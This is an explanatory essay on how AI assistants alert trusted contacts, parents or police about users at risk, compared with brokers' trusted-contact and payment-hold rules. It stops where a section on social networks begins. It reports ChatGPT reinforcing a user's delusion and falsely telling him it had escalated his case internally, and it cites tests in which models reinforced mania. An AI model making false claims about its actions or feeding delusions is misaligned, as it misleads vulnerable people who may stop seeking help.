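# Trusted contacts and the duty to warn for AI assistants

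## What does it mean for an AI assistant to alert someone about a user?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Some users tell them that they want to die or to hurt another person. The operator, the company that runs the assistant and decides how to handle such conversations, can keep its response inside the conversation or send a third-party alert, which is a message telling someone other than the user that the user may be in danger or a danger to others.

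Sophie Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst from the United States, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she had moved in with her parents the previous autumn, sleeping badly and increasingly anxious. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors. None of them knew she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend. She had told ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry using a prompt from Reddit. The family found out months after her death, when the friend asked to see her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

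ChatGPT praised her courage, advised her to seek professional help and gave her the number of the US suicide and crisis line, 988. It is unclear whether she contacted it. While she was alive, nobody else learned anything from the conversation.

Nothing in the record shows that an alert would have saved her. OpenAI had no such feature at the time. If it had, she would have needed to sign up, and according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else’s final ...*, her prompt instructed the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, describes her as deeply ashamed of falling apart. Someone in that state might have declined to name a contact, or might have stopped confiding in the chatbot once she knew that doing so could lead to a message to her family.

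Reiley believes the problem began earlier, when the chatbot gave her daughter an outlet for thoughts that would otherwise have reached her friend, her therapist or her parents. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, also found fault with the conversation. ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist, and never helped her find a way to do it. On that view, a better reply should have come before any alert. Still, the people best placed to act lived with her and did not have the information they needed. Should the company that held it have been able to pass it on, and on what terms?

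### From a kind reply to a call to the police

An operator has more options than silence and an alarm. In rough order of intrusiveness, they are:

1. Supportive reply: the assistant acknowledges what the user has written, and refuses anything that would help the user do harm.
2. Crisis referral: the assistant points the user to a hotline or emergency service, without telling anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT sends Americans to 988, people in Britain to Samaritans and everyone else to an international directory of helplines.
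3. Urging the user to call someone: the assistant encourages the user to contact a friend, a relative or a professional, perhaps suggesting how to begin. The user still decides whether anyone hears.
4. Alerting a trusted contact: the operator writes to a person whom the user has named in advance for this purpose, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature has allowed for adults since May 2026.
5. Alerting a parent: the operator writes to the parent of a teenage user. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who have linked their account to their child's may get a notice of possible acute distress, without the transcript. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* extends the notices to linked teen accounts that the company has closed over violent threats.
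6. Alerting police or a threatened person: the operator tells someone who may have the power to use force, or someone who may have to flee. A call to the police can lead to a welfare check, a visit by police or emergency workers to see whether a person is safe.

The order is only rough, since a calm officer at the door may harm a teenager less than a message to a violent father. Another option doesn't fit neatly into any of the six. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that she would like a trained human to step into the conversation at some point. The outsider who learned of the danger would then be a professional the user could talk to immediately, and the family would not be told.

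### What the model writes and what the company does

When an "AI assistant" alerts someone about a user, strictly speaking, a company sends the alert. The model (the trained program behind the assistant) produces text in a chat window, such as a supportive reply, a crisis referral or a suggestion to call a friend. An alert requires a system that detects the conversation, a rule about when to act, the recipient's name and address, and usually an employee who reviews the case before the alert is sent.

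At OpenAI, conversations are first flagged by automated tools, including classifiers, which are programs that score a conversation for signs of a given danger. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, though in August 2025 it had written only that it "may" do so. OpenAI also stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", and its 2026 account still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others.

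An AI model can tell a user that it is alerting the company when it is not. For nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When he stopped believing this, he wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. Adler calls these false promises. Brooks was by then safe enough to be sceptical, but a person in the middle of a crisis who reads that help is on its way might reasonably stop looking for it.

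Conversely, the absence of any mention of review in a reply is no evidence that nobody will read the conversation. The layer that a company builds around its model also does not always make it much safer. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 variants of AI models on simulated users in crisis. It found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the same developers' models accessed through an API.

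### Ana, Ben and Carl

Three invented users will make the differences concrete.

- Ana, an adult, writes that she will end her life tonight.
- Ben talks to his assistant over six weeks, during which he sleeps less and less and comes to believe that he has a secret mission.
- Carl names a former partner and writes that he intends to hurt them.

Ana is a danger to herself, and an alert would break the confidence of the person it is meant to protect. Her wishes therefore matter a great deal, including what she wants tonight and what she may have asked for when she was calmer. Carl is a danger to his former partner, who has no part in the conversation, has agreed to nothing and cannot take precautions against an unknown threat. If an alert required Carl's consent, he could block a warning meant to protect someone else. The right recipient is also different, because a friend Carl chose as his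 trusted contact might well take his side. That leaves the police or the former partner, and OpenAI's published account mentions telling the police but not the person under threat.

Courts and legislatures developed the legal terms for this largely for psychotherapists, after California's *Tarasoff* ruling of the 1970s. A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell a threatened person, or someone who can protect them, about a danger. A duty to protect is a broader obligation to take reasonable steps against the danger, which may include a warning. A permissive disclosure rule allows, but does not require, someone to break confidence in an emergency. The idea of a warning fits Carl's case well because there is somebody to warn, but it fits Ana's badly because the threatened person already knows about the danger.

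Ben is the hardest of the three to classify. Ana's danger is clear from one sentence, and the hours after it matter. Ben may never write an alarming sentence, and he may sound happier every week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes a health service's description of mania as including "grandiose ideas", more energy and less need for sleep. Someone who read all six weeks of Ben's messages at once would probably recognise mania, but might miss it if they read only one day's messages.

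OpenAI described this kind of user in an August 2025 post, which imagined someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. The post conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger or even reinforce the belief. Since then, the company has worked on risks that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier conversations and that the assistant can use for a limited time when a serious concern arises. In the company's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The work covers only these two dangers, and Ben has mentioned neither.

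Models now respond much better to people like Ben. In Transluce's simulated conversations, older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania 69% to 82% of the time, while the newest ones did so roughly 2% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. But those figures measure only replies, and a model that gently declines to affirm the secret mission still hasn't alerted anyone. Trusted Contact wouldn't have helped much either, even if Ben had signed up and named his sister, because the feature responds to talk of suicide or self-harm.

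### How many conversations are at stake

The best-known numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" and 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is roughly one user in 670 in a situation like Ana's and one in 1,400 in a situation like Ben's. The post gives no rate for situations like Carl's.

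The Australian Psychological Society put the two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer rates. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but did not update the percentages. If the first percentage still holds, the suicidal group is now about 1.35 million people. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still based its figure of "more than a million" on the October 2025 data. The models, users and safeguards have all changed since then, so applying these numbers to late 2026 is extrapolation.

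OpenAI's estimates were rough to begin with. The company wrote descriptions of each kind of conversation, reviewed them with outside clinicians, and used real traffic to estimate how often such conversations occur. OpenAI notes that for events this rare, small changes in method change the result a lot. A system that catches a useful share of the dangerous conversations will also flag some harmless ones. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post does not report how many of the flagged conversations were truly dangerous, or how many dangerous ones the system missed. The groups also overlap, since one user can show several kinds of sign, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

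The weekly figure of 1.2 million also doesn't show how many different people it covers over a year. The total could be 1.2 million if the same people appear every week, or tens of millions if different people do. The figure counts what people wrote, not what they did afterwards. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and the figure leaves out anyone who hides every explicit sign from the chatbot.

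Even so, the numbers are good enough to rule out some policies. If an operator sent an alert for every user in the 0.15%, or 1.2 million people a week, it would send about two alerts every second. No team of reviewers could read each case carefully first, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it already has. Any workable alert therefore needs a threshold well above "this person has written something explicit about suicide", and some people below that threshold will be in real danger.

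## How do the alert features in today's AI assistants work?

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, its alert feature for adults, on 7 May 2026. The company keeps the number of alerts manageable by covering only people who have signed up and having a human reviewer approve each alert before it is sent. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the feature as an extension of the alerts that parents of teenage users could already receive.

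Suppose Ana, the invented user who writes that she will end her life tonight, had set up the alert feature a few months earlier and named her brother as her trusted contact.

### From the invitation to the message

Ana opens the settings, enters her brother's name and email address, and ticks a consent box. OpenAI recommends adding a phone number and talking to him first. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* gives sample sentences, including one she could use to tell him that a phone call would be the best way to check in.

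Her brother gets an invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the ChatGPT app. He must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea) but doesn't need a ChatGPT account. OpenAI therefore has his name and contact details before he agrees, and he can object by declining. The feature stays off until he accepts. If he declines or doesn't respond within a week, ChatGPT prompts Ana to choose someone else. She can have only one contact, so there is no backup if her brother is asleep or on a plane.

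On that night, automated monitoring flags what Ana has written. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her brother and encourages her to contact him herself, with a few suggestions for how to begin. No person has read the conversation at this point. According to *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main help page for the feature, no reviewer gets the conversation and the contact isn't alerted unless the user receives this notice. (The rule presumably applies only to this feature, since OpenAI's staff also read conversations flagged for violence.) So Ana shouldn't first learn of an alert when her brother calls. She may also see a warning about an alert that a reviewer then decides not to send.

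The early notice could work better than the alert itself if it gets Ana to ring her brother straight away. It also gives her time to try to block the alert. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether a removal during the review would stop the message. If she removed her brother, he would get a short note saying that he is no longer her contact. This might or might not worry him, because OpenAI tells contacts that removals can happen for different reasons.

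Next, a "small team of specially trained people" reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour, but has not published how often it succeeds. An hour is quick for someone who has been getting worse for weeks, but it may be too slow for Ana. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

If the reviewers decide that the conversation may indicate a serious safety situation, her brother gets a message. OpenAI's sample message says that the user recently discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and asks the contact to reach out. It adds that the systems may have misread how she feels. It doesn't quote the chat, give the time of the conversation, or indicate whether she mentioned a plan.

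Her brother then has to decide what to do. Unlike the reviewer, he knows Ana, but he has much less information than the reviewer had. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises him to ask her plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life, and to offer to call a crisis line together. If he can't reach her, he should try another way, perhaps through someone else who could check on her. If he believes she is in immediate danger, he should call emergency services. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, so under this design he would have to make that call himself.

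Either of them can end the arrangement, but it is easier for Ana, who can remove him in the settings. Even to correct his phone number, she has to remove him and send a new invitation, and she has no active contact until he accepts it. He can decline the first invitation through a link. Once he has accepted, he has to write to OpenAI's support staff to be removed, which may take up to a week according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. OpenAI had promised in its launch post that contacts could remove themselves "at any time".

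If Ana's brother actively declines, she can never invite him again. This protects people from repeated requests, but it also means he can't undo his choice if he clicks "decline" because he mistakes the first email for a scam.

### Limits, and NPR's search for the feature

OpenAI offers Trusted Contact only in personal accounts, not in shared workspaces such as ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu. If a student names a contact on her personal account but confides in ChatGPT through her university account, the feature won't alert that contact.

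The trigger is narrow too. At launch OpenAI described it as talk of self-harm, but by August the help page mentioned only suicide. Only the wording may have changed, but if the rule did too, the feature no longer covers an adult who injures herself without wanting to die. Neither version covers threats to other people, such as Carl's threats against a former partner.

A bigger problem is that users have to know the feature exists. When NPR looked into this in September 2026, its reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, her editor and several other users they asked had never come across a mention of it while using ChatGPT. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention Trusted Contact either. When Lim asked the chatbot about it, it answered that it saw no general feature of that kind and suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only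 after Chatterjee replied that she meant OpenAI's ChatGPT, and then explained, accurately, that users must set the feature up in advance.

The mistake may be excusable because Lim and Chatterjee were speaking to ChatGPT's voice version. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available there, though the company was working on it. Until then, users who prefer to talk don't have the feature. In typed conversations, Raila said, ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who seem suicidal and very distressed. That is late, because the contact still has to notice the invitation and accept it. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

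Raila also told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. A company might reasonably describe roughly 900,000 sign-ups that way, even though that would be only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users. The overall rate also wouldn't show how many suicidal users are enrolled. People who have been through a crisis before might sign up more often than others, while people who are ashamed of their thoughts might do so less.

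### Alerts to the parents of teenagers

OpenAI launched the version for parents first, on 29 September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April sued the company. They accused OpenAI of inadequate safeguards and of reinforcing their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI rejected the accusations and argued that he had circumvented ChatGPT's safety measures, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

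A parent and teenager must first link their accounts. Either can send an invitation, which the other must accept. Safety notifications are then on by default and arrive by email, text message or push notification.

At first, ChatGPT alerted parents only to signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for violations of its rules on violence (Moon, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, 2026), and in August it announced alerts about disordered eating. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check the self-harm and eating cases before an alert goes out, but the review of accounts closed over violence "may differ". The alert names the type of concern but, like alerts about adults, leaves out the conversation.

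Teenagers have less say over alerts than adults. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention notifying the teenager before an alert goes to the parent. A teenager can stop the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but OpenAI then informs the parent. OpenAI is also more willing to send alerts about teenagers. It accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that there would be some false alarms, but argued that it was better to alert a parent "than to stay silent". Its launch post for Trusted Contact expresses no such preference.

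At the 2025 launch, OpenAI was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. More than a year later, its help page doesn't mention OpenAI contacting them. OpenAI tells parents to call emergency services themselves if their child is in immediate danger, but this only works if they have seen the message, and OpenAI describes no way of checking that they have. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, so OpenAI cannot alert a second one if the first doesn't respond.

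Parental alerts stop when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then notifies the parent and the teen and unlinks their accounts. The new adult has no contact listed unless she sets up Trusted Contact. In South Korea, Trusted Contact starts at 19, so as the help page is worded, 18-year-olds there would have neither parental alerts nor Trusted Contact.

### A test with invented teenagers

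The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the most detailed outside test of these alerts. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families. The institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that some of its money comes from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates.

In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent account. In each conversation, a tester posed as one of four invented teenagers in a crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted between a few minutes and an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

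In July and early August, testers also ran a longer set of 990 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of these prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it.

On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. The testers then sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which called for a crisis resource. They again received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither alert included the time of the conversation. The testers kept writing about the same dangers but received no further alerts.

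The Tech Times headline *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes this last result look worse than it is. An alert did arrive in that run for each of the two kinds of danger, and a parent doesn't need 251 alerts to learn that a child is in danger. The three-day delay in the summer and the lack of any alert from the new accounts are much more worrying.

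The institute infers that alerts depend on how much sensitive material an account has accumulated, not on how serious a message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then writes about suicide one evening might not trigger an alert. OpenAI has a different explanation. When a parent asks to link accounts, the company checks the parent's identity, since a mistake could connect a child to the wrong adult or to "a bad actor", and this check can take several hours. A representative told Tech Times that, once the check is complete, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

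The institute responded that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. It did not say how many, and the accounts linked for less time cannot show whether OpenAI's systems recognised the danger. The new accounts also had less history than the older ones and had been linked for less time. Linking new accounts a day before starting the conversation would separate these two explanations.

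OpenAI's explanation doesn't cover the accounts that had passed the three-hour mark. A parent who links the accounts because of one frightening evening may not get an alert until the evening is over.

AI mental health apps designed for teenagers have been faster. In the institute's evaluations of these apps, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The caller also finds out whether anyone picked up.

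### Meta AI and the other assistants

Meta announced its own alert feature in July 2026, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for chats with Meta AI in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person checks each flagged chat before the alert goes out. Meta linked this human check to its ongoing work to improve detection, so the check may not be permanent.

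Meta alerts parents even when a teenager's intent in an AI chat is unclear. It was more cautious when it announced its earlier alerts about teenagers' Instagram searches, warning that sending too many could make them "less useful overall" (quoted in PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms*). The AI chat alerts contain advice for the parent but not the teenager's exact message, according to The Next Web (2026). They started in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to offer them worldwide by the end of the year.

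Meta's announcement includes no trusted contact for adults, but the company was building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seem to be at imminent risk of suicide, as it already does for posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under that plan, emergency responders might come to Ana's door, but Meta would not alert her brother. Meta did not mention asking for her consent beforehand.

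| | Trusted Contact in ChatGPT | Parent alerts in ChatGPT | Parent alerts in Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Serious self-harm concern, possible disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Signs of suicide or self-harm risk, including ambiguous ones |
| Recipient | One adult named by the user | One linked parent or guardian | Parents who supervise the teenager's Instagram account |
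| Consent | User signs up and contact accepts | Parent and teenager both agree to link accounts | Parent uses Instagram supervision |
| Reviewer | Trained staff, with a target of under an hour | Trained staff, though the process may differ for closed accounts | A person checks every flagged chat, for now |
| Content sent | General reason and advice, no chat | Type of concern and sources of help, no chat | Notice and expert advice, without the exact message |

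It is harder to establish what Character.AI, Google and Anthropic do. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described them as similar to those OpenAI was planning. But parental controls can consist entirely of settings and usage limits, so their existence doesn't show that a parent would hear about a crisis.

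Common Sense Media tested Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT and Meta AI, using teen accounts where they were available. It reported that the chatbots missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis. These results concern only the chatbots' replies, so they don't show whether Google or Anthropic would contact anyone.

### Missing results

By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Meta appeared to have published how many alerts it had sent about conversations with its assistant, how many were false alarms, or what happened to the people concerned. Meta publishes a count of the emergency referrals it makes over posts on its social networks, so it should be able to publish one for Meta AI. OpenAI could presumably report how often its reviewers dismiss a flagged conversation, because a reviewer has to decide on every case before OpenAI alerts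 a trusted contact.

It is harder for OpenAI to learn what happens after an alert. The user may never mention the subject to ChatGPT again, and OpenAI's instructions for trusted contacts include no step for reporting back. Unless someone contacts the company, it may not know whether its message reached the brother in time or whether Ana was in danger at all.

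## What do trusted contacts at banks and brokers show?

American stockbrokers have had to ask customers for a trusted contact since February 2018, eight years before OpenAI brought the idea to ChatGPT. The requirement comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA's main worry was theft from older people. Retired people usually have no way to earn the money back. Americans aged 60 and over reported more than $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025, 59% more than the year before (Almazora, 2026, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*). Many victims are too embarrassed to report anything. Allowing for unreported fraud, the Federal Trade Commission estimated losses of about $81.5 billion for 2024 (InvestmentNews,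 2026, *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*).

Brokers are well placed to notice a suspicious transfer because they handle the payment order. But privacy rules limit what they may tell outsiders about a customer's account, and customers can reasonably complain if a broker withholds their money. An employee who had doubts about a transfer therefore had good reasons to process it and say nothing.

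### A name on file

Under FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information*, a broker must make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact, who must be at least 18. The rule covers individual customers of all ages. Customers can still open an account without naming anyone.

When the account opens, the broker must explain in writing what it may later discuss with the contact. It may disclose account information to address possible financial exploitation. It may also confirm the customer's current contact details and health, or ask whether the customer has a legal guardian, executor, trustee or someone with power of attorney. The SEC has confirmed that these disclosures comply with its privacy rule, Regulation S-P, because they rest on the customer's consent, help to prevent fraud or follow other legal requirements. Brokers were still asking about this in January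 2026, when FINRA repeated the guidance in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026).

Rule 4512 doesn't require the contact's consent, so a man could first learn that his aunt has named him when her broker calls. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its feature off until the contact accepts.

The contact gets no power over the account and cannot place or cancel orders. This is sensible because people can use such powers to steal. FINRA's definition of financial exploitation includes taking control of someone's money through a power of attorney or guardianship. A customer can therefore name a nephew without trusting him with her savings. The drawback is that the nephew can only talk to her and the broker.

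### Pausing a payment

Talking is of little use once the money has gone, so FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a broker temporarily hold a payment or a securities trade. The customer must be 65 or older, or an adult who the broker reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The broker must also reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, has tried to, or will try to.

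Within two business days, the broker must tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account why it placed the hold. It can leave out anyone it cannot reach or reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. It must also start an internal review immediately.

| Longest hold, in business days | What the broker needs |
|---|---|
| 15 | A reasonable belief, the notices and an internal review |
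| 25 | A review that supports the belief |
| 55 | A report to a state regulator, another competent state agency or a court |
| 145 (proposed) | Continued belief, and no answer from the authority despite follow-up |

A regulator, agency or court can end a hold early or extend it. A broker doesn't have to place a hold, but if it does and follows the rule, FINRA won't discipline it under three other rules, which cover ethical conduct, misuse of customers' money and account transfers. In return, the broker needs written procedures, trained staff and records of each decision. The rule doesn't protect the broker from a lawsuit by the customer.

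Congress created a different safe harbor, a conditional shield from liability, in the Senior Safe Act of 2018. It covers banks, credit unions, insurers and investment advisers as well as brokers. A firm and certain of its employees are not liable for reporting suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to a regulator, the police or adult protective services, the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. The employee must act in good faith and with reasonable care, and staff must have learned beforehand how to spot and report exploitation and why they need to respect customers' privacy.

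The Act doesn't require anyone to report, and it protects only reports to authorities, not a call to the customer's daughter. To call her, a broker relies mainly on the permission it obtained under FINRA Rule 4512. Banks can offer trusted contacts too, but FINRA's rules don't apply to banks, and federal law doesn't require them to ask for one.

### Edith's transfer

Edith, an invented customer aged 80, asks her broker to sell $150,000 of shares and send the money to a man she met online three months ago. He says he needs it by Friday to release an inheritance. Edith named her daughter as her trusted contact when she opened the account.

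The employee who takes the order asks a few questions and passes the case to the compliance department, since only supervisory, compliance or legal staff may place a hold. Because Edith is over 65, nobody has to decide whether her mind is failing, and the compliance officer only has to reasonably believe someone is trying to cheat her. He places a hold on the transfer. If he restricts the whole account, he must still allow ordinary payments, such as her bills.

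By the end of the second business day, the broker has told Edith and her daughter about the hold and the reason for it, which can be done by voicemail. The daughter can't cancel the transfer, but she can drive over, ask whether her mother has ever seen this man on a video call, and tell the broker what she learns. The money is still in the account after Friday.

If Edith still wants to send it, the broker can extend the hold to 25 business days. After reporting the case to a state agency, the broker can extend it to 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. The hold then expires unless an authority has stepped in. An agency may well need longer. In a 2020 FINRA survey of its member firms, about 53% of those that responded had been unable to resolve some payment cases within 25 business days. Of those firms, about 59% reported that such cases took 51 to 100 business days on average.

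A few changes to the story show the limits of the rule:

- If the broker reasonably believes that the daughter is behind the request, it can leave her out. If it has no such suspicion, it will notify the very person who is exploiting Edith.
- If the friend is genuine and Edith simply wants to be generous, the broker has no grounds for a hold, however unwise the gift.
- If Edith's memory is failing but nobody is exploiting her, the broker may call her daughter about her health, but Rule 2165 doesn't let it stop the transfer. FINRA considered covering this situation and said it had received too little comment to decide.
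- If Edith is 62 and healthy, the rule doesn't apply to her at all.

FINRA wants to change the last of these. In August 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a new Rule 2166, which would let brokers delay a suspicious payment or trade for any adult customer by up to 10 business days. In January FINRA had proposed five days, partly out of concern for customers' autonomy, but firms and advocacy groups pushed for a longer delay. The same filing would raise the maximum hold under Rule 2165 to 145 business days, or nearly seven months. In March, Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, had warned against "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have decided.

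Congress is also close to extending holds to mutual funds. The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act passed the House 414 to 2 in June 2026 and the Senate by unanimous consent on 18 November. Funds that opt in could delay a suspicious withdrawal by 15 business days, or 25 if they confirm the exploitation, and would have to ask their investors for a trusted contact. The bill still needed the president's signature, Almazora reported the next day.

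### Why more than half of investors have no contact

In a 2024 survey by FINRA's educational foundation, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. Of the people without a contact, 81% did not recall being asked for one, and 49% said they would be willing to name someone.

Outright refusal explains only a small part of the gap, since at most about one investor in ten remembers being asked and still has no contact. Some of the others without a contact may have forgotten a line on a long form, and some opened their accounts before 2018. If everyone who said they were willing named someone, the share with a contact would rise to about 68%, though people often agree to things in surveys that they never do.

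The wording may discourage some people from naming a contact. SIFMA's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), a comment letter from the securities industry's main trade association, argues that customers would understand "emergency contact" more easily than "trusted contact". FINRA's August filing would let brokers use either term. FINRA has also tried to clarify that the contact cannot control the account, which suggests that some customers fear they can. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, asked FINRA to clarify how firms use and verify these designations. Some customers name a contact for one account and overlook the rest, so FINRA proposes to let one choice cover all of a customer's accounts at a firm.

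No one appears to have published an estimate of the losses the rules have prevented. In a 2020 review, FINRA called the rules "helpful and effective tools", but it based this on feedback from the people who use them. Reported losses have risen steeply since 2018, but this is only weak evidence against the rules, because criminals have also become more active and better equipped.

The drawbacks of holds are just as hard to measure. FINRA acknowledges that a hold can make customers miss investment opportunities, feel that the broker is interfering, and move their money elsewhere, but it cannot quantify these effects. *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze* (Cohen, 2026) describes an 86-year-old from Dallas who tried to withdraw money from his account. His broker, Edward Jones, imposed a temporary hold, and he eventually moved to Merrill Lynch. A customer's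 departure doesn't show whether a hold was a mistake, because a customer under a swindler's influence might leave just as angrily as one the broker had misjudged.

### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

The hold protects Edith's money whether or not her daughter answers the phone. Her daughter makes the hold more useful, but the broker could have placed it even if Edith had never named a contact. OpenAI has no similar way to protect Ana. It could end the conversation, but she would be in just as much danger, and the assistant could no longer urge her to call someone. Her protection depends almost entirely on whether her brother sees the message and knows what to do. Two business days is a reasonable deadline for telling a contact about a frozen transfer, but it would be too long in Ana's case.

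Brokers also know much more about their customers. They have a name and a home address, and often years of transactions that make a sudden $150,000 transfer stand out. They can phone Edith and ask about it. The operator of an AI assistant may have little more than an email address, and it can't be sure that the person typing is the account holder or that they aren't writing fiction.

A broker can also learn from its mistakes more easily than an operator can, because it knows how much money was at stake and can often find out whether the recipient was a swindler. If Ana is alive a week after an alert, her brother's call may have saved her, or she might not have acted even without it. Brokers have had easier feedback since 2018, yet there is still no published figure for what their holds achieve. Operators would find their results harder to measure and would have to plan for that from the start.

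The most important difference for consent is that Edith has been deceived about her friend. She doesn't want to give her savings to a criminal, so the broker is protecting what she herself wants. Ana may be mistaken about her prospects, but nobody is deceiving her and she may not want anyone to intervene. Her closest financial counterpart is a customer who knowingly gives away everything she owns, and Rule 2165 doesn't let a broker stop that customer. An alert against Ana's wishes therefore needs a justification that FINRA's rules don't provide.

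The financial rules let brokers call a trusted contact in some situations where ChatGPT wouldn't notify one. Suppose Ben tells his broker to sell all his shares to pay for his secret mission. The broker couldn't use Rule 2165 to block the sale, because nobody is exploiting him. But if Ben had named his sister as his trusted contact, the broker could call her to check on his health, whereas ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature wouldn't notify her.

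Several features of the financial system would still work for an AI assistant. An operator could ask every adult for a trusted contact at sign-up, as brokers must, and explain in writing what it might later tell that person. It could also skip a contact it had good reason to suspect, such as Ana's brother if she had written that he was beating her.

Brokers have a legal duty to ask customers for a trusted contact, but only 42% of investors have one. Because people have to find OpenAI's feature for themselves, its take-up probably won't be higher, though investors and chatbot users are different groups. Those who do find it may also have the same problem as customers with several accounts. If Ana names her brother in ChatGPT and then confides in Claude, Anthropic won't know about him.

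## What happened when social networks and schools sent alerts about people at risk?

In October 2014, a British charity let people on Twitter sign up for alerts about someone else. This was nearly the reverse of the stockbroker's approach, in which the customer says whom the broker may call.

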